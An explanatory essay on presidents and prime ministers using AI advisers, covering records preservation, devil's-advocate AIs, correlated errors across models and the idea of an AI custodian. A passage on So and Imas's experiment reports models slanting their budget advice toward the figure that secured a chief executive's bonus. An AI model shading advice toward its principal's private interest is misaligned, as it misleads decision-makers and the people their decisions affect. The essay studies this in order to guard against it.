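In a letter dated 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, told Donald Trump that he must preserve his official exchanges with AI chatbots. The demand also covers his staff and advisers, and it names Grok, which Trump had reportedly asked about Venezuela, along with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Raskin and Garcia asked for a briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026) says the briefing would be closed-door and would cover the president's use of chatbots and how the White House preserves, secures and monitors the exchanges.

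A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, according to The Korea Times. Which records that covers depends on what the administration thinks the law requires. On 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". The executive branch customarily treats the office's opinions as binding. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* called the opinion surprising because presidents had traditionally complied with the Act without serious objection.

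American Oversight, a watchdog group, and the American Historical Association sued. On 20 May Judge John D. Bates ruled that the White House must keep following the Presidential Records Act, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. According to American Oversight, the order binds everyone who advises the president, along with the staff of the National Security Council, the White House Office and the U.S. DOGE Service. The list does not include the president, which is an important gap if he uses the AI directly.

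The dispute then reached a federal appeals court. At a hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where a president's authority over his own work documents ends, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) also describes sceptical questioning. Judges sometimes put their sharpest questions to the side they end up supporting, so this is a weak guide to the result. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

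No public report describes the briefing taking place or a fuller reply to the letter. As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could ask for information but not compel the White House to provide it. Cortellessa notes that they would be in line to chair their committees in a Democratic House, and as chairs they could issue subpoenas.

### Paying for a model that keeps its logs

The funding condition DiNapoli suggests depends less on the president's goodwill. Congress would forbid spending on a presidential model unless its saved prompts, outputs and logs satisfied the Presidential Records Act. Engineers would build the logging into the system, so the president wouldn't have to remember to save anything.

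The condition would apply only to a model that Congress pays for, not to a visitor's chatbot or an app on the president's own phone. The president might still choose the government model because it had access to classified reports. DiNapoli's version also takes its standard from the Act. If the courts struck down the Act, a condition that referred to the president's duties under it might require nothing, so Congress would do better to list the records it wants.

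Congress may not get to read a record even if it is preserved. Executive privilege allows presidents to withhold some confidential communications, and DiNapoli notes that deliberations with an AI would raise the question of whether the privilege applies. The usual justification is that advisers speak more frankly when their words stay private. An AI has no career to protect, so this argument is weak for its answers. It is stronger for the president's questions, which can reveal fears and options that would interest a rival government. Courts might reasonably protect the questions more than the answers, although a question is often easy to guess from its answer.

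### Records that arrive before the decision

Even with a perfect archive, the prime minister would still have ordered too little gas. Someone who knows the subject can reply only if the record reaches them while the leader can still change the decision.

| What happens to the exchange | When others see it | Can they change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader sends it round for comment | Within minutes or hours | Yes |
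| An official account copies it to staff overnight | The next morning | Only if the leader waits |
| Congress asks for a briefing | Weeks or months later | Rarely |
| Archivists preserve it | Usually years later | No |

The Presidential Records Act belongs mainly in the last row. The public can't request records under it until five years after a president leaves office, and presidents can restrict access to confidential advice for up to twelve years. Later accountability still helps investigators establish who suggested what, and a leader who expects historians to read the exchange may ask more careful questions.

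A government could combine an official AI account with a waiting period so that advisers can reply before the leader's order goes out. If the prime minister asked about gas at eleven at night, the account would send the question and answer to the energy adviser at six the next morning, and the order could not go out before ten. The adviser could point out in one line that a pipeline had closed. Advisers would see the exchange even if the leader forgot to mention it, but not if the leader consulted an AI on another phone.

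A leader who knows that staff will read everything may stop asking the AI embarrassing questions, including useful ones such as whether a favourite policy has failed. Limiting the overnight copy to conversations about decisions the leader is about to sign would reduce that risk, but someone would have to decide which conversations count. Freedom of information requests have a similar problem. New Scientist obtained seven prompts that Peter Kyle had typed into ChatGPT as Britain's technology secretary, including one asking which podcasts he should appear on. The government then rejected requests for broader lists as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch.

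When a journalist asked how to tell whether a president using an AI is still meaningfully in control, Bryson answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use". A log can show that the prime minister asked about gas and got the answer 80, but it looks the same whether the prime minister then spent an hour testing the assumptions or signed straight away. AlgorithmWatch wants officials to show how they challenged or accepted the choices an AI made, and a reader would learn more from that than from the transcript. But somebody has to ask for that explanation and be willing to argue with it, and a prime minister's staff may be reluctant to do either.

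## Keeping rival advice in front of the leader

Logs and waiting periods help only if somebody is willing to argue with the AI's answer. A government could instead make opposing arguments part of the consultation, so that a prime minister who asks the AI about gas at eleven at night also gets the case against its answer. The simplest way is to assign a person or a system to object.

### Assigning someone to object

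A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option, whatever their own view. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk later wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had shown the same benefit for dialectical inquiry, which sets a rival plan with opposite assumptions against the first.

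Sincere dissenters seem to do more good than devil's advocates. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on a compensation case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some versions, another member argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Both made the same scripted arguments, so the only difference was whether the dissenter seemed to mean them.

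*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison, which suggested that devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for their initial view. The paper's own experiment compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned position, or knew that it contradicted that position. Sincere dissent beat all three versions on the number and quality of solutions people produced, even when the advocate really held the assigned view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

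These results are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no opposition and Nemeth compared them with real opponents. A prime minister who hears no objections should gain from appointing a devil's advocate. But if the energy adviser sincerely wants 100 days of gas, the prime minister would do better to phone that adviser.

Governments have also struggled to make the role permanent. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, CIA director William Colby proposed a formal way to challenge intelligence analysis. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that officials neither created a body to do this nor issued a directive on when to do so. Alexander George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) and judged devil's advocacy "of some help" against conformity, despite serious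 difficulties in practice. They credited multiple advocacy with helping uncover avoidable errors, but governments had applied it so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate.

### Letting an AI object

If an AI raises the objections, nobody has to risk a career by doing so. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI in this role, using an earlier generation of models. It challenged either the group's majority view or another AI's recommendation, and they found tentative evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it.

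*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put an AI devil's advocate into groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member felt less isolated, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. The paper suggests that too many objections could overload a group and lead people to stop using the tool.

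The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts the others didn't, and the group had to pool them to identify the best candidate. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when people agreed too fast. It didn't know the candidates' ratings. Groups with the AI unanimously chose the right candidate 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent for groups without it.

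A cabinet has the same problem if only the energy adviser knows about the closed pipeline. An AI with no information about the pipeline could still get the adviser to mention it. When the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. But Córdova and colleagues didn't test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and prompts, so it may have contributed little. Participants also earned a bonus if they all chose the right candidate, an incentive that rival ministers lack.

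A leader alone with an AI would probably gain less. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a single challenger frees other people from the majority, even if the challenger is wrong. At eleven at night, no one else is in the room. The AI can argue against 80 days by warning of a cold February, but it can't get an adviser who has gone home to mention the pipeline. The leader also knows the AI would argue the opposite on request, which may make its objections as easy to dismiss as a role-player's.

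Whoever writes the AI's instructions could weaken its objections without removing them, and a leader might not mind. If the objections are strong, the leader can tell the AI to stop, which is much easier than silencing an energy minister. I therefore doubt that a leader would keep using this design through a busy month.

### Several agents behind one screen

DiNapoli would give the president a single interface, which he calls a hub, and each agent behind it would work from its own classified and unclassified data. He prefers several agents to one partly for safety. If the briefing agent invents a fact about an adversary, the error may never reach the other agents, because they search separate collections. A system in which each agent has a defined job is also easier to audit.

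This separation stops a mistake from spreading between agents, but they can still make the same mistake independently. If they all run on the same model, the Treasury and Energy agents may both plan for an average winter because of their shared training, which would look to the president like two departments agreeing.

Dividing the agents by department rather than by function seems better for preserving rival advice, because the agents would know different things. An Energy agent, for example, could read the pipeline report. Agents divided by function, such as briefing, legal analysis and criticizing plans, might all read the same material, and the critic would be another assigned devil's advocate.

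The hub still has to report the disagreement. If the Energy agent estimates 100 days, the Treasury agent estimates 70 and the hub reports 85, the president never learns that they disagreed. Showing each agent's answer separately would avoid this but give the president more to read.

Departments could tamper with their own agents, and the office that runs the hub could tamper with all of them. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) reports on a workshop in which experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. It warns that the agency that builds and owns an AI adviser could gain influence over decisions, and that the best-funded agencies are likely to build the most capable advisers. A president would probably keep using the hub because a single screen is convenient, but that convenience also makes it tempting to read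 only the blended answer.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying models from different companies diversifies a leader's advice less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. A leader who picks the three most accurate models may therefore get three that tend to make similar errors.

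Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth:

equivalent independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The majority opinion of 100 people set the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings.

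The formula gives these results for panels of different sizes:

| Average correlation between errors | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The 0.77 correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared older OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because he measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who sensibly give every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

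Even when models from different families fail more independently, the practical benefit can be small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined pairs drawn from 15 models, inferring from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' activity.

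The reason is that shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, then

share accepted by both = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

When two models each wrongly accept 20 percent of cases, lowering the correlation between their mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each wrongly accept only 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. A leader may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one that differs more from the first.

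Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so a prime minister who saw every model's answer would nearly always have the correct one, but would still have to work out which model to believe.

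Sometimes every model gets the answer wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading ones from mid-2026, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is about 5 percent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Newer models will have solved some of those problems, but even the most capable models in an advisory pipeline will miss the ministry's report if none of them has it. Giving one model different sources therefore matters more than adding a fourth supplier.

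### When AI advisers disagree

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. Three AIs improved accuracy over one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, accuracy was 70.6 percent with one AI and 73.7 percent with three. Five AIs did not significantly improve accuracy over one.

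People who had the right answer kept it only 21 to 42 percent of the time, depending on the task, when all three AIs gave the wrong one. They kept it 60 to 75 percent of the time when one of the three AIs dissented from the wrong majority. But dissent also made people less likely to follow a majority that was right. A split of three to two among five AIs lowered people's confidence in most tasks and left them no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

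The advisers in this experiment were simple statistical models that the researchers had selected to give varied predictions, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Commercial language models that share more errors would presumably agree on a wrong answer more often, and people in the experiment resisted least when their advisers did this.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports less encouraging results on dissent. The study showed people the separate outputs of an AI system that combined different types of data. People followed the system more when its outputs agreed, but seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions, even though disagreement was a useful sign that the system might be wrong. People may not have used this sign because the display didn't explain what the disagreement meant. A leader's screen should therefore show why the answers differ, for example that one model assumed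 an average winter and another a cold one.

Using models from several companies makes an advisory system fairly hard to tamper with, because each company controls only its own model, though staff could choose models that tend to agree. A leader would probably keep using such a system, but perhaps for the wrong reason, since three models give three chances of hearing the answer the leader wanted.

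### Objections first, or options only

A single AI could instead be required to show the human advisers' strongest objections before recommending anything. After the gas meeting, the energy adviser would write one sentence, such as "Don't go below 100 days while the pipeline is closed." The AI would show it whenever the prime minister asked about the reserve. This design seems to be untested, but it has an advantage over a devil's advocate because the adviser believes the objection.

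The AI should quote the sentence in full. If it summarises the objection as "the ministry favours caution", the prime minister may take this as the adviser's best argument, and a weak argument can count against the person making it. Quoting also makes tampering easier to detect, because advisers can check their own words. However, whoever collects the objections could still leave one out.

The AI could still rebut the objection, and the adviser couldn't reply. Advisers also can't object in advance to something nobody has suggested, such as renting storage abroad. A leader would probably tolerate one sentence from each of two advisers, but not a page from each of twelve.

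Another option is an AI that sets out the choices and never recommends one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) mentions "evaluative AI" as one way to encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. For the gas reserve, the AI would give the case for and against 80, 100 and 120 days. Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop also suggested that an AI could check that leaders had considered all the major alternatives, and so make them less dependent on whatever they heard first or last.

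However, the recommendation may be the AI's least influential part, since the agent in Anthropic's trial mainly influenced the analysts' earlier choices. An AI that never recommends still decides whether to plan for an average winter and which options appear. A list of 60, 70 and 80 days makes 80 look cautious, so anyone who can edit the list can steer the decision.

I doubt any leader would put up with this for long, because they would naturally ask next, "Which would you choose?" If the AI refuses to answer, some leaders will switch to one that will.

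### A custodian for the AI

George wanted a neutral custodian to manage the debate among human advisers. A custodian for the AI would oversee its instructions, its sources and its reporting line. Most of this work happens before the leader asks the AI anything, so it doesn't require reading the leader's private conversations.

A custodian would need to test the advice as well as rewrite the instructions, because changing the reporting line would not be enough. In So and Imas's experiment, models that reported to an external auditor were supposed to work independently of the chief executive, but when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, 41 percent of their explanations still mentioned the bonus.

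The same experiment suggests checking whether recommendations cluster around the figure that suits the leader. When models reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at risk, 9.7 percent of them recommended a research budget of $40,000 to $50,000, a narrow range around the figure that would just secure the bonus. When the bonus was already safe, only 2.2 percent did. One such recommendation would not look suspicious, but a custodian who asked the question several hundred times could see the cluster. For gas, the equivalent would be answers that cluster at the reserve that frees just enough money for the prime minister's hospital announcement.

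The custodian is also the person best placed to tamper with the AI. Leaving one report out of its sources could move the answer by 20 days, and the prime minister would have no reason to suspect it. One safeguard is to let rival ministries read the AI's instructions and list of sources. The energy ministry would notice if its pipeline report was missing, and the finance ministry would notice if someone had told the AI to plan for the coldest winter in twenty years. Neither ministry could detect a change the supplier made to the model itself.

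A leader could replace an awkward custodian with a loyal one, as with any official. But leaders would find this design easier to live with than the others, because they would have no extra advice to read and no refusals to put up with. If the official AI can also see ministry files that a public chatbot can't, a leader has a selfish reason to use it. This design is therefore the most likely to last, provided the leader trusts the custodian not to read the questions.

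### The gas reserve under two designs

Suppose the prime minister consults three models from three suppliers, none of which can read the ministry's files.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The models answer 80, 80 and 85 days, and all assume an average winter | Evidence that models often share errors; the figures are invented |
| None mentions the pipeline | Follows from the example, since the report isn't public |
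| The prime minister becomes more confident in a figure of about 80 | Evidence from experiments with the public, not with leaders |
| The prime minister orders 80 days without phoning anyone | Conjecture |

The experiments support different predictions about what would happen if one of the models could read the ministry's files and answered 100. Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that the prime minister would be less inclined to follow the other two, while *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests that the disagreement might make no difference. Asking the third model for its reasons would reveal the pipeline, but the prime minister might not ask.

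Now suppose there is one official AI with a human custodian.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The custodian adds the pipeline report to the AI's sources | Conjecture, since somebody has to tell the custodian that the report exists |
| The custodian tells the AI to disregard any political benefit to the prime minister | Some evidence, from a few mostly older models advising a fictional company |
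| The AI reads the report and answers 100 days | Conjecture, though a current model should manage it |
| The prime minister uses the official AI and not a personal phone | Conjecture, and Donald Trump's late-night calls point the other way |
| The prime minister orders 100 days | Good evidence that AI advice can change opinions, but little of it from leaders |

The custodian does better here only because the AI gets the missing fact. Three models given the same report would probably have done as well. If nobody tells the custodian about the pipeline, the official AI will also answer 80. The prime minister may then trust that answer more than a public chatbot's, because the official AI is supposed to have read the ministry's files.
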